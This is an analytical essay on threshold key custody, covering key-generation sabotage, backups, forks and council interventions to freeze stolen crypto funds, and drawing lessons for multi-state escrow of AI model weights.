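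Three unrelated failures would be an extraordinary coincidence, which suggests a common cause. That cause could have been sabotage, but if the sticks were the same model and the same staff had prepared them on the same day, one defect or mistake could also have disabled all three. Prosecutors later reported signs that gave rise to "an initial suspicion of electoral fraud", according to Swissinfo, and the canton suspended its e-voting trial until the end of 2026.

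If the researcher is right, the saboteur needed only a few minutes with the sticks and did not have to know any PINs. The self-erasing feature stops a thief from guessing the PIN, but it also lets anyone with physical access to a stick destroy its contents.

### One participant who spoils the key

A threshold key can also be unusable from the moment its holders create it. Trail of Bits showed in 2024 how one participant in key generation could secretly raise the number of shares needed to use the key.

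In Shamir's scheme, one person who knows the secret draws the curve and hands out the points. To avoid trusting any one person with the secret, modern systems have every participant draw a curve. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl want a 2-of-3 key. Each draws a line and sends each of the others the line's height at that person's position.

| | Line crosses the axis at | Slope | Height at position 1 (Anna) | Position 2 (Ben) | Position 3 (Carl) |
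| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna's line | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben's line | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Carl's line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

Each participant adds up the heights for their own position, which gives shares of 13, 19 and 25 on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. Any two participants can recover the 7, but none of them knew it beforehand.

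Now suppose Carl secretly adds the cube of the position to his line, which makes it a curve. This adds 1, 8 and 27 to the shares, which become 14, 27 and 52. A line through Anna's and Ben's points crosses the axis at 1, and a parabola through all three points crosses it at 13. Recovering the 7 would take four shares, but only three exist.

The participants check one another's work. Each publishes a disguised version of the numbers that define their curve, and the others confirm that the heights they received fit it. Carl's heights pass because they lie on the curve he published. The only sign of trouble is that his list of numbers is too long. Trail of Bits found ten codebases that did not check the length, including the reference version of the signing scheme FROST. It reported the flaw to the maintainers in January 2024, and four of them said they had fixed it or planned to.

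A test signature before anyone deposits money would expose the problem, but only if exactly m holders take part. A saboteur might change a 5-of-9 key to 9-of-9 instead of making it unusable. The key would then pass a test in which all nine holders took part, but one missing holder, instead of five, would be enough to block signing.

The greater danger comes when holders replace the shares of a key that already controls money. Trail of Bits found no vulnerable software for that procedure, but warned that the attack would work against several published designs and that the money would be "irrevocably lost". But if the saboteur, Carl, reveals what he added, the others can subtract 1, 8 and 27 to get their proper shares back, so he could demand a ransom for that information.

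### Copies, drills and new shares

Copying keys protects against loss, but every copy gives a thief another place to look, as Benaloh and colleagues warn. If nine holders each store one copy of their key elsewhere, and each original and copy has an independent 5% chance of being lost and 5% chance of being stolen, the effect depends on the threshold. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the copies raise the chance of theft from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 1,300, while the chance of lockout was already tiny. Under an 8-of-9 rule, they cut the chance of lockout from 7% to 0.02%, and theft remains very unlikely at 1 in 15 million. Copies are therefore most useful with a high threshold and may do more harm than good with a moderate one.

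Some backups remove the protection of a threshold. Fireblocks' *Perform DRS process* describes a product that splits each customer's key into three shares and never brings them together, but also offers a recovery service that works even if Fireblocks shuts down. For this to work, customers must have enough material to sign without Fireblocks, so a thief who steals that material and can decrypt it has the whole key. If the backup is encrypted, the decryption key must also be kept safe, and StakeHound says Fireblocks lost such a key.

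Copies also need testing. Fireblocks discovered the faulty backup during a drill in April 2021, long before StakeHound could have needed it, since Ethereum did not yet allow withdrawals of staked ether. But StakeHound had already deposited the ether, so the discovery came too late. If the drill had taken place before the first deposit, StakeHound would only have needed a new key.

In a useful drill, exactly m holders sign a harmless message or decrypt a test file, and different groups take turns until every share has been used. With nine holders and a threshold of five, two groups are enough. The holders also have to restore each backup on a clean machine, because a successful signature doesn't test the backups. A drill proves only that the keys worked that day. Basel's spokesperson said that some of the staff there had opened the ballot box "countless times".

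Drills matter mostly because holders can discover missing shares and replace them. Few other measures reduce the risk of lockout as much without making theft easier. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share in any year and nobody replaces it, about 40% of the shares will be gone after ten years. A 5-of-9 arrangement has about a 27% chance of having locked by then. Checking every year and replacing missing shares reduces that ten-year chance to about 0.03%.

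Replacing a lost share takes enough working shares to meet the threshold. Under an 8-of-9 rule, the holders can replace one lost share but not two, and under 9-of-9 they can't replace any. A high threshold therefore makes lockout more likely and repair harder.

The old shares also remain dangerous after a replacement, because any five of them in a 5-of-9 arrangement still give access to the same key until the holders delete them. The new shares might not work, so it is safer to test them with exactly five holders before deleting the old ones, although a thief has two sets of shares to steal from in the meantime.

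## Who can reverse a theft or a freeze

The owners of the frozen Parity wallets had valid keys but could not use them to move their funds. The Kelp thief had a valid key to an address that held other people's ether. Only someone with the power to override the keys could help the owners or stop the thief.

Errors and thefts will keep happening, and some can be undone only by someone who can move funds or change contracts without the owner's signature. Whoever has that power can also seize or freeze an honest owner's money, which is an argument against building any remedy. A network must therefore either accept that some losses are permanent or give someone the power to take anyone's funds.

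Judging by the cases so far, errors and thefts will almost certainly continue. Only some of the losses require someone who can override the keys to reverse them. White hats returned what they took from Ronin in 2024, and Norwegian authorities seized some of the funds stolen from Ronin in 2022 after the thieves had moved them. But the Parity ether had no thief to catch, and stolen ether that a thief keeps in a private wallet on Ethereum is also out of reach without such an override.

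### The DAO fork of 2016

Ethereum has reversed a theft once. The DAO was an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum, and in June 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in the contract to drain about 3.6 million ether. According to Travers Smith, that was a third of the fund's capital and worth $50–60 million. The stolen ether went into a copy of the fund whose rules prevented withdrawals for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do.

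They settled on a hard fork, a rule change that the whole network adopts. Developers publish software with a new rule that takes effect at a chosen block. Computers that install it follow the new rule from that block on, while the others reject the new blocks and continue under the old rules. This fork's rule moved the fund's ether to a contract from which its investors could withdraw their money. It left earlier transactions in the record and changed only who held the ether.

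In a poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87% of the votes favoured the fork, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. Supporters wanted to stop a thief from keeping a large share of a young network's currency. Opponents thought that the contract's code, including its flaw, was the agreement, and that reversing one transaction would lead to demands to reverse others. The fork took effect on 20 July. Some opponents kept running the old software, and their network survives as Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the ether.

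The fork was a seizure, since it took ether from an address without using the address's key. But no small group could have carried it out alone, and people who objected could keep using a ledger that didn't include it.

### Four attempts to free the Parity ether

Parity's customers could point to this precedent, and they had a better case in one respect. Nobody disputed who owned the ether, so restoring it would not take anything from anyone.

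Buterin had already proposed, in October 2016, letting people reclaim ether from accounts that had become unusable through certain common mistakes, such as creating a contract that ended up with no code. His proposal, EIP-156 (EIP stands for Ethereum Improvement Proposal), was limited to cases in which the true owner could be proved mathematically. It would have needed an extension to cover the Parity freeze, because the wallets holding that ether still had code and only the library they depended on was empty.

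In December 2017 Parity published four versions of a more general rule, which would let the creator of a deleted contract put new code at its old address. Hacking Distributed's *Parity Proposals’ Potential Problems* explains why this was dangerous. Other contracts relied on the fact that the code at an address could change only by being deleted. Suppose an employee, Dave, uses a temporary key to create an exchange contract for his boss, Bob. Bob later deletes the contract to stop a hack, but some customers' software keeps sending tokens to the address. Under Parity's rule, Dave could install code there that forwards the tokens to himself, even though creating the contract had given him no lasting power over it under the existing rules.

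A revived contract would also keep its old address, so any program that trusted that address would trust whatever code Dave had installed there. Auditors would have had to recheck contracts they had approved on the assumption that this could not happen. Hacking Distributed took no position on whether to free the ether. It recommended that any rescue be a one-off fork covering a list of contracts chosen after a long public review, and that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor the developers of Ethereum's software officially support it.

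EIP-867, from early 2018, set out a standard form for requesting a rescue but did not itself free any funds. Each request would include a machine-readable list of changes, and each change would either move ether or place code at an address. Supporters wanted a predictable procedure instead of a political fight over each loss. Critics feared it would make exceptions routine and turn the developers who handled the requests into judges. Yoichi Hirai, one of the editors of such proposals, resigned over it in February 2018, citing a risk of breaking Japanese law.

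EIP-999, which Afri Schoedon of Parity wrote that April, was the narrowest of the four attempts. It would have made a single change, putting a corrected copy of the library at the old address. Every wallet would have worked again with its existing owners and threshold, and no balance would have changed. It avoided the general danger that Hacking Distributed described, because creators of other contracts would have gained no new power. But it came from the company that had made the mistake and ignored a warning about it, and the largest beneficiary was a foundation linked to Parity's founder. In a poll weighted by ether, about 55% of the votes were against, 39% were in favour, and the rest were neutral. The poll was not binding, but Parity said it would not split the network over the issue.

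No later fork is known to have restored the library, so the ether is almost certainly still frozen in 2026. At the early December price of about $1,580, the 513,774 ether would be worth around $810 million, five times its value when the wallets froze.

The merits of the two cases don't easily explain the vote. EIP-999 would have harmed fewer people than the DAO fork, which took funds from the thief and split the network. But the DAO theft involved about 4% of all ether, while the Parity freeze affected about 0.5%, so many more holders had a stake in the DAO rescue. Requiring the consent of a whole network makes the power to reverse a theft or freeze hard to abuse, but it may also leave victims without help when there are too few of them for other users to care.

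### Arbitrum moves a thief's ether

After the theft from Kelp DAO on 18 April 2026, part of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, was in the thief's address on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's Security Council did not need network-wide consent to act, because its 9-of-12 multisig can replace the contracts on Ethereum that control the network. One of these contracts, the Inbox, carries messages into Arbitrum.

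*Security Council Emergency Action* (Arbitrum Security Council, 2026) describes how the council replaced the Inbox's code with a version that could send a message in any address's name. The council used it to send a message in the thief's name instructing a transfer of the ether to a holding address, then restored the original code. It did all of this in a single Ethereum transaction, without the thief's signature.

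The council dates the operation to 11:26 pm New York time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared almost 23 hours earlier. The council presumably meant 20 April, which would put the operation about 58 hours after the theft. The rescue worked only because the thief had not moved the ether for more than two days.

Arbitrum said the council had acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity and without affecting other users. Griff Green, a member, wrote that the council had spent "countless hours" debating the technical, practical, ethical and political sides of the decision. According to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026), Green also said that nine of the 12 members, the minimum required, backed the freeze.

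Most replies on Arbitrum's forum supported the rescue, but several asked what would stop the council from using the same method for something else. One called the scope of its power "effectively unlimited". Another pointed out that the council had published no criteria for bypassing governance and no rule about who could ask it to do so.

The critics were right about the scope of the council's power. If the council can send a message in any address's name, nine of its members can move any asset on Arbitrum. An attacker who captured nine members' keys could therefore take a company's funds from a 15-of-20 wallet without any of the wallet's own keys.

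### The same ether in governance and in court

The council let Arbitrum's token holders, who vote directly or through delegates, decide what to do with the ether. On 25 April Aave Labs, which develops the lending service Aave, joined Kelp and others in proposing to send the ether to a joint recovery effort. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) estimated that this would take about 49 days, including two weeks of discussion and polling, a two-week binding vote and several compulsory delays.

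An early poll gave the proposal nearly 91% support, according to MEXC. The delegates' disagreements were mostly about who should benefit. One argued that Arbitrum's users should recover everything before holders on other networks received anything, because only Arbitrum had been able to save the money. Others asked what would happen if there was not enough for everyone.

On 1 May, lawyers for another group of claimants, families with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea, served a restraining notice on Arbitrum's token holders as a body. The notice, as posted on the forum by Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, covered three judgments totaling about $877 million before interest and forbade any transfer of the ether on pain of contempt of court. Bankless reported that council members, voters and even ordinary token holders might be personally liable if the ether moved.

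The families argued that the ether was North Korean property because investigators had attributed the theft to North Korea, and that US terrorism laws let them collect from it. According to index.vn, Aave replied that a thief does not come to own what they steal. The council had justified the freeze partly by what law enforcement told it about the thief's identity, and the families based their rival claim on a similar attribution.

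On 8 May a federal judge in Manhattan allowed a vote to move the ether to a company controlled by Aave Labs. The restraint would still apply, so the company could not legally touch the ether. The original plan had been to send it to a 3-of-4 multisig with signers from four organisations, rather than put it under a single company's control. Aave Labs amended the proposal to match the order and told delegates that their vote would not decide who owned the ether, a question the judge also left open.

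Courts may order a body that can move funds without keys to use that power, or to stop using it. Travers Smith, a law firm, describe how thieves took $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in 2022 and placed some of it in Oasis, a lending application. The English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to retrieve the assets by exploiting a known flaw in the application's contracts. Oasis had apparently never meant to have that ability. In *Tulip Trading*, the Court of Appeal found it arguable that Bitcoin's developers owe duties to people who have lost access to their coins. Travers Smith, who acted for the claimant, read the judgment to mean that whether they do depends on how much control the developers have.

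### Used again after the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from wallets run by the exchange Binance, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Within about a day, Arbitrum's council had used the same forced-transfer method to move 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of the network's own tokens, together worth about $31 million. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) notes that, as a side effect, the transfers invalidated transactions the thieves had signed in advance for the same positions in the account's transaction sequence.

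Far more of the stolen money was in dollar tokens, whose issuers can freeze any balance on their own authority. Torpey (2026) reports in *Masks Off* that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion and Circle over $800 million, and calls much of the industry's decentralisation "more theater than technical reality". Only a hard fork, however, could have taken back the ether on Ethereum. The day after the theft, 195,460 ether, worth about $440 million, was still in a wallet the thief controlled, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*.

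Token holders were again deciding what to do with the assets on Arbitrum. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote on returning them to Binance had reached quorum by 2 December, and that a delay of at least 18 days would follow. A court in Abu Dhabi gave other holders of the stolen funds six weeks to hand them over. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) adds that Binance must keep whatever it receives separate from its own money until ownership is settled.

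### Speed, numbers and bystanders

Cronos, a blockchain backed by the company Crypto.com, offers a cruder example. On 30 August 2026 an attacker inflated the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed $120.4 million against it. Cronos's validators stopped the chain and restored it to the last block before the attack. Daodu (2026) explains in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* that the rollback recovered about $111 million but erased everybody's transactions from the previous hour and 54 minutes. The attacker had already moved the remaining $9 million to other networks.

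| Case | Who decided | Authority | Time from loss to action | Effect on others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The DAO, 2016 | Most of the network | Users' choice of software | About five weeks | The network split in two |
| Parity, 2017 | Most of the network | Users' choice of software | No action | None |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Nine council members | Powers in the network's rules, with police input | About 58 hours | None reported on the network, but legal threats to voters |
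| Cronos, August 2026 | The validators | Control of block production | Halted within two hours | Nearly two hours of unrelated transactions erased |

Smaller groups decided faster, but the harm to bystanders depended more on what they changed than on how many people decided. Arbitrum's nine members altered one address, while Cronos's validators altered everyone's. EIP-999 would have altered only one contract, but it still failed.

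Avoiding harm on Arbitrum also depended on tracing the money correctly. Travers Smith warn that if such interventions become common, an innocent person will eventually lose funds because an investigator mistakenly linked their address to a theft. That person would have had no hearing beforehand, though the long delay before release would at least have left time to complain.

### Replacing the money instead

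Victims can sometimes be compensated with other funds instead of recovering their original assets. Sky Mavis repaid Ronin's players from new investment, and the rescue fund for Kelp raised over $300 million from other companies. Compensation doesn't require power over anyone's keys, so it doesn't create a new way to steal, but it does require someone able and willing to pay. Parity's customers could have been compensated with any other 513,774 ether, but they had no such backer.

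Compensation can also be partial or late. After the Drift theft, the token issuer Tether committed $127.5 million to a fund that would repay victims out of future revenue. Victims were to receive tradable tokens representing their claims. A victim who needs the money immediately has to sell those tokens for whatever buyers will pay.

After stolen assets are recovered, someone must still decide how to divide them and who bears the remaining loss. Aave Labs' proposal put the shortfall in Kelp's backing at 76,127 rsETH, but its own figures of 152,577 tokens in claims and 40,373 in reserve imply a shortfall of 112,204. At that week's prices, the ether that the council froze on Arbitrum in one transaction would have covered about 37% of the smaller shortfall or 25% of the larger. ForkLog reports a risk manager's estimate that Aave would lose about $124 million if all rsETH holders shared the loss,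 and $230 million if only holders outside Ethereum's main network bore it.

### Can a recovery power be narrower?

Arbitrum's arrangement does poorly on limited scope, better on delay, and somewhere in between on separate membership.

The council can take funds at once, but token holders need weeks to release them. Acting quickly makes sense for a theft, because the ether would have been gone long before a vote. If the council took an honest owner's funds by mistake, the owner would be locked out for those weeks, but the money would still be there.

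Separate membership also gives some protection, because the council took the ether but a larger electorate decides where it goes. During the on-chain vote, a delegate noticed that the transaction would move about 0.05 ether less than the proposal stated, so at least one person outside the council was checking the details. Token holders also replace half the council every six months, and one such election was under way when the council froze the Kelp ether, according to BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026). But the two groups overlap, since one council member took part in the debate as a delegate. More importantly, the separation depends on rules and restraint. Nine members could technically use the same method to send another message in the holding address's name and take the ether without a vote.

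Limits on the scope of a power work only if the people they bind cannot change them. A function that could move funds only to one holding address, up to a daily cap, would be much safer than the council's general power to replace code. But it would offer little protection if the same nine people could replace it. Putting the limit in unchangeable code would prevent that, but then nobody could repair a fault in the recovery system.

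In May 2026, a contract in Arbitrum's governance system turned out to have a flaw that could have removed the system's right to propose changes on Ethereum, according to a later notice from the Arbitrum Security Council. The council used its emergency powers to fix the flaw. A council that could only freeze stolen funds would have been safer for users, but it could not have made that repair.

A group can have the power to recover funds without the power to seize them if the rightful recipient is known in advance. For example, a wallet can let its owners name a backup address and allow a separate group to send the funds only there, after a week's notice during which the owners can cancel the transfer. The group could cause a nuisance but could not enrich itself unless it also controlled the backup address. EIP-999 would similarly have returned each wallet to the owners already on its list.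 The rightful recipient is usually known in advance when keys are lost or software breaks, so owners can prepare for these cases without giving anyone the power to take their money.

A contract's designer usually can't specify in advance who should receive stolen funds. The Kelp thief had used stolen tokens as collateral to borrow ether from Aave's lenders, so by the time the council acted, the lenders, the holders of Kelp's token and North Korea's creditors could all make some claim to the ether. Somebody has to choose between such claims, and a body that can take funds from one address and choose who receives them has the power to seize. Dividing that power between a council that can only hold funds and a separate body that can only assign them would not reduce it, but an attacker would have to capture both.

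## What the cases teach about AI weights held in escrow by states

Arbitrum's council could move a thief's ether without the thief's key because a blockchain balance is only an entry in a record, and whoever controls the record's rules can change it. If too few key holders remain to decrypt an AI model's weights, no council or vote can recover them, because an encrypted file has no such record behind it. States that jointly held the keys would face the same two dangers as a bridge's owners, capture and lockout, but the consequences would differ.

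### Who proposes shared control

States may want a say over a model's weights to stop any one government from using a powerful model alone, or to avoid being cut off from it. The second reason became more pressing in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Access partly returned within weeks. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the episode reinforced other countries' worries about depending on the United States. Requiring more states to approve the release of weights makes it harder for one government to act alone but easier for a few to block access, so states that join for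 different reasons will want different thresholds.

Only Forethought gives definite numbers, with its 6-of-9 rule. Five of the nine founding members it proposes, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the same note, suggests in its footnotes using Shamir's method to divide the secret.

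The 6-of-9 key rule doesn't match the project's voting rule. Releasing a model's weights would take two-thirds of all votes and two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could veto a release. But any six of the other eight members could use their key shares to decrypt the weights without US consent, if they also had the encrypted file.

A comment in the online discussion *intelsat as a model for international agi governance* proposes instead giving founding members encrypted chunks of the weights. If each chunk had only one copy, a single founder could block everyone by losing or withholding its chunk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would leave the decryption keys to a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators. It mentions joint decryption by several parties as an option but doesn't specify how many.

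Other schemes would share control more tightly or not at all. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) surveys "shared model governance", in which every party must agree before a model runs. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving each party a different piece of the model itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers giving the complete weights to a licensed company or agency in each participating country.

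| Proposal | What each party holds | Fewest parties that can use the model | Fewest that can block its use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought | A share, for nine states | 6 | 4 |
| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | A veto | All | 1 |
| Martic and colleagues | A piece of the model | All, unless somebody retrains a missing piece | 1 |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | A complete copy | 1 | All |

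*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a related scheme in which states would jointly sign the rules that AI chips enforce but would not hold keys to any particular model.

Forethought's note cites no cryptocurrency theft or freeze, and the other proposals don't appear to either. Martic and colleagues wrote in 2018, before any of the bridge thefts, but the losses at Ronin, Harmony, Multichain and Bybit were public when Forethought published its note in January 2026.

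### Theft without a trace

Ethereum's public record showed the Ronin withdrawals immediately, although Sky Mavis took six days to notice them. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and changes no public record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts weights with nuclear material, which nobody can duplicate, but adds that frontier models can reach terabytes in size, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect.

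Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI made public in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, sending it over a one-gigabit connection would take a little over six hours, long enough for a defender who monitors outgoing traffic to notice. Much of this protection is lost in an escrow where every member state stores the encrypted file, because a thief working for one of them already has the file and needs only the key, which may be no longer than the 78 digits of a Bitcoin key.

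*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests watching public releases for models unlocked without permission. That would catch a state that published the weights but not one that ran them in secret, which a government seems more likely to want to do. Bridge operators usually learn from a theft that their effective threshold was lower than they thought, but members of an escrow might never discover that theirs was too.

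### New keys do not protect old copies

After a break-in, a bridge can move its remaining funds to new keys. Chainflip's thief could keep using the old key only on bitcoin that nobody had moved yet. States can't protect encrypted weights this way, because anyone who copied the file still has it. Issuing new shares of the same key doesn't help if a thief has already collected enough old ones, and re-encrypting the weights under a new key protects only the new file.

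Each state would therefore have to guard or destroy every share it had ever held, including forgotten backups, for as long as the model was worth stealing, which may be only a few years. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could train an equally good model after two years with about an eighth of the computing.

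### Whom a lockout hurts

The Parity freeze left nobody able to access the ether. But a frozen escrow of AI weights might hurt only the states that relied on it, because the developer may keep a working copy.

If the developer keeps a usable copy of the weights, the escrow protects other states from being cut off but does not restrain the developer or its government, which can run the model without anyone's permission. The developer and its government would also lose nothing if the escrow stopped working, and might even prefer that. If the escrow holds the only usable copy, its members do restrain one another, but a lockout would leave all of them without the model. Forethought's project seems to need an escrow of this second kind, since it is meant to guard against an American takeover.

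A state locked out of an insurance escrow could fall back on open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off once the state has a copy, but these models are weaker. British and American government evaluators tested models on a simulated corporate network that took 32 steps to break into. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Access to the best models still makes a considerable difference, at least for cyber defence.

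If the members lost the decryption key, they could not restore it with a vote like those on the Parity ether. They would need a spare copy of the key or the weights, or they would have to train the model again. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that individual frontier training programmes in 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. However, an attacker could not open the file by capturing a council like Arbitrum's, because no council would have the power to override the key shares.

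### One approval gives away everything

The largest difference between bridges and escrowed weights is how much each approval releases. Five signatures at Ronin released a stated sum, and the rebuilt bridge capped daily withdrawals. Approving the decryption of a model gives the receiving machine all the weights, and nobody can take them back.

An escrow would probably encrypt the terabytes of weights with one ordinary key and have the states jointly decrypt only that short key. The computers running the model would then hold the weights in readable form, unless special hardware protected them. Forethought's proposal would put half of the project's data centres in the United States, the country the key shares are meant to restrain. Once six members had agreed to run a model there, the shares would no longer keep the weights from the American government.

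Forethought's remedy is to equip the data centres with kill switches that every founding member's leader could use. A kill switch can stop a model from running but can't retrieve a copy. If any leader could use one alone, the blocking number would also fall to one, whatever the key rule was. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches and offers a milder version in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

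Special hardware might prevent data centre operators from reading the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes weights that only chosen chips can decrypt, but says this is unlikely to withstand physical attacks unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially. Aarne and Petrie similarly warn that extracting a powerful model may require compromising only one device. If so, an escrow with seven careful key holders would have an effective threshold of one whenever the model was in use.

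Better hardware still has to be developed. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among the field's priorities.

Splitting the model would avoid having all the weights in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an internationally monitored data centre could compute one essential layer while other computers did the rest. But someone with most of a model can try to train a replacement for the missing part, whereas someone with too few shares of a key learns nothing about the key.

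Martic and colleagues used image recognition and game-playing programs to measure how much training it takes to restore a model with a missing piece. The difficulty depended more on the type and location of the piece than on its size. They concluded that splitting a model might be feasible where training is very expensive. Their experiments predate today's large language models, so they don't show how long a missing layer would delay a determined state.

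### Keys in a vault

Many of the thieves in the cryptocurrency cases reached keys on computers connected to the internet. Each state could instead store its share of the key on a device that never goes online, in a guarded building, and bring it out only when the delegations meet in one room. A bridge can't work this way because its users withdraw money all day, but a model might enter or leave escrow only a few times a year. With these precautions, most of the bridge thefts would seem to have little bearing on states.

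This objection is right about several cases, as the table shows.

| Case | Would offline keys and rare ceremonies have prevented it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ronin and Harmony | Yes | The thieves got their signatures through connected servers |
| Chainflip | Yes, if its account is right | The thief copied shares over the network |
| THORChain | Very probably | The thief needed many signing rounds |
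| Multichain | Only if separate people had kept the devices | One man controlled all the servers |
| Bybit and Drift | No | The rightful holders approved the transactions |
| Kelp | Probably not | The signer had false information |
| Parity | No | The owners still had every key |
| Prime Trust | No | The company lost recovery phrases etched on steel |
| The cryptographers' and Basel elections | No | Holders lost a key or could not use their USB sticks |

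If states held one ceremony a year, a hostile delegation using the THORChain thief's method would need about 16 years to learn one share, provided the others refused to repeat failed rounds.

The four thefts that offline keys would have prevented cost about $740 million, while the three that depended on deceiving the signers (Bybit, Drift and Kelp) cost about $2.1 billion. These totals partly reflect how much money each target held, but they show that a large danger remains even when keys are protected from theft. Bybit's signers were already using hardware wallets. Somebody still has to bring a file to an offline device and explain what the file is, and a delegation that relies on the host's screen could be deceived as Bybit's signers were.

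Of these cases, the two elections were most like the ceremonies that states would hold, and both ended in lockout. Taking keys offline can replace a risk of theft with a risk of lockout.

Rare ceremonies may also become frequent. Sky Mavis chose a low threshold because some validators were slow, and Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to get through a busy month. If a developer released a new version of its model every month and the escrow covered them all, seven delegations would have to meet 12 times a year. Somebody would probably suggest approving several versions in advance, or leaving the devices with a permanent secretariat. The secretariat would then have sole control, much as Multichain's chief executive did.

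Shared suppliers are harder to avoid. Few governments could design and build a tamper-proof device alone, so several would probably buy from the same company. Bybit's signers were not independent because they all relied on Safe's website, and a shared networking library apparently created the same problem for Chainflip's validators. A device could leave the factory with a weakness that keeping it in a secure vault would not fix.

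Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in every device, one built by each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A hidden weakness in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. The part that compares the outputs would still need a casing that both sides trust, or several nested casings from different blocs. The device would also stop working if either processor failed, so the design again reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of lockout.

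### Seven states under a 5-of-7 rule

Suppose seven states each hold one share and any five can decrypt the weights. There are 21 possible groups of five, and any three states can block decryption.

If one supplier's equipment holds five of the shares, an attacker who takes over that supplier can copy all five through a malicious update. One compromise is then enough, even though five governments are supposed to agree. A faulty update could also destroy the same five shares and lock everyone out.

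If four suppliers' equipment holds two, two, two and one of the shares, an attacker has to capture three suppliers, because even the two largest have only four shares together. Lockout takes only two suppliers, because any two have at least three shares.

| Shares in each supplier's equipment | Suppliers to capture for theft | Supplier failures that cause lockout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
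| 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 each | 5 | 3 |

No single supplier can lock the escrow if none equips more than two states. With seven states, that takes at least four suppliers.

States can also fail together for political reasons. If three allies withdraw after a quarrel, the remaining four are one short of the five shares needed to decrypt the weights or issue new shares. The three allies can't decrypt the weights either. After the first two departures, the remaining five could still have issued new shares, but any one of them could have blocked this by refusing to take part. A 4-of-7 rule would survive the loss of three allies, but those allies would then need only one more state to take the model.

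An attacker can exploit both alliances and shared suppliers. Suppose the three allies keep their shares in a common system, and one of the suppliers equips two states outside the alliance. Breaking into the allies' system yields three shares and breaking into the supplier yields the other two needed, so two break-ins are enough. Someone who considered only suppliers, or only alliances, would have counted three break-ins. The members can raise the number back to three by ensuring that no supplier equips more than one state outside the alliance, since breaking into a supplier then adds only one share to the allies' three.

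Forethought's nine countries include two such natural groups. Under its 6-of-9 rule, any four countries can block decryption, so either the five intelligence partners or the four chip-making countries could freeze the escrow. The intelligence partners would need only one other member to decrypt the weights. If a breach of their shared intelligence systems also exposed their key shares, an attacker would need only one more share, making the effective threshold two breaches instead of six. Forethought doesn't specify how each country would store its share, so it's unclear whether this danger is realistic.

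A state can also stay in the escrow and refuse to approve anything until it gets what it wants. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which proposed that institutions share control over running an AI system, warned that holders who shut down their parts too often would make the system useless. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar problem with chips whose rules expire unless all the major states sign new ones. Any one of those states could refuse to sign until the others met its demands, so they would let a smaller number of states extend the old rules. They also say that n minus k votes can block a change under k-of-n voting, but blocking takes one more than that. Under a 5-of-7 rule it takes three votes, so a state that negotiated for two would not have a veto.

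An escrow could also use two thresholds. Moving the weights to a new data centre might need approval from five of the seven states, while renewing permission to run the model at an existing one might need only three. Five states would then have to refuse renewal to stop the model, rather than the three that would be enough if renewal also needed five approvals. But three states could keep a model running after the other four had decided it was dangerous.

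### Checks for concentration

These checks test whether five states' approvals really require an attacker to defeat several independent parties.

| Check | Case behind it |
| --- | --- |
| No owner, host or administrator can reach five shares, even indirectly | Multichain's cloud account |
| Permission to act for another state expires automatically | Axie DAO's forgotten permission at Ronin |
| No company's software or equipment holds more than two shares | Chainflip's networking library |
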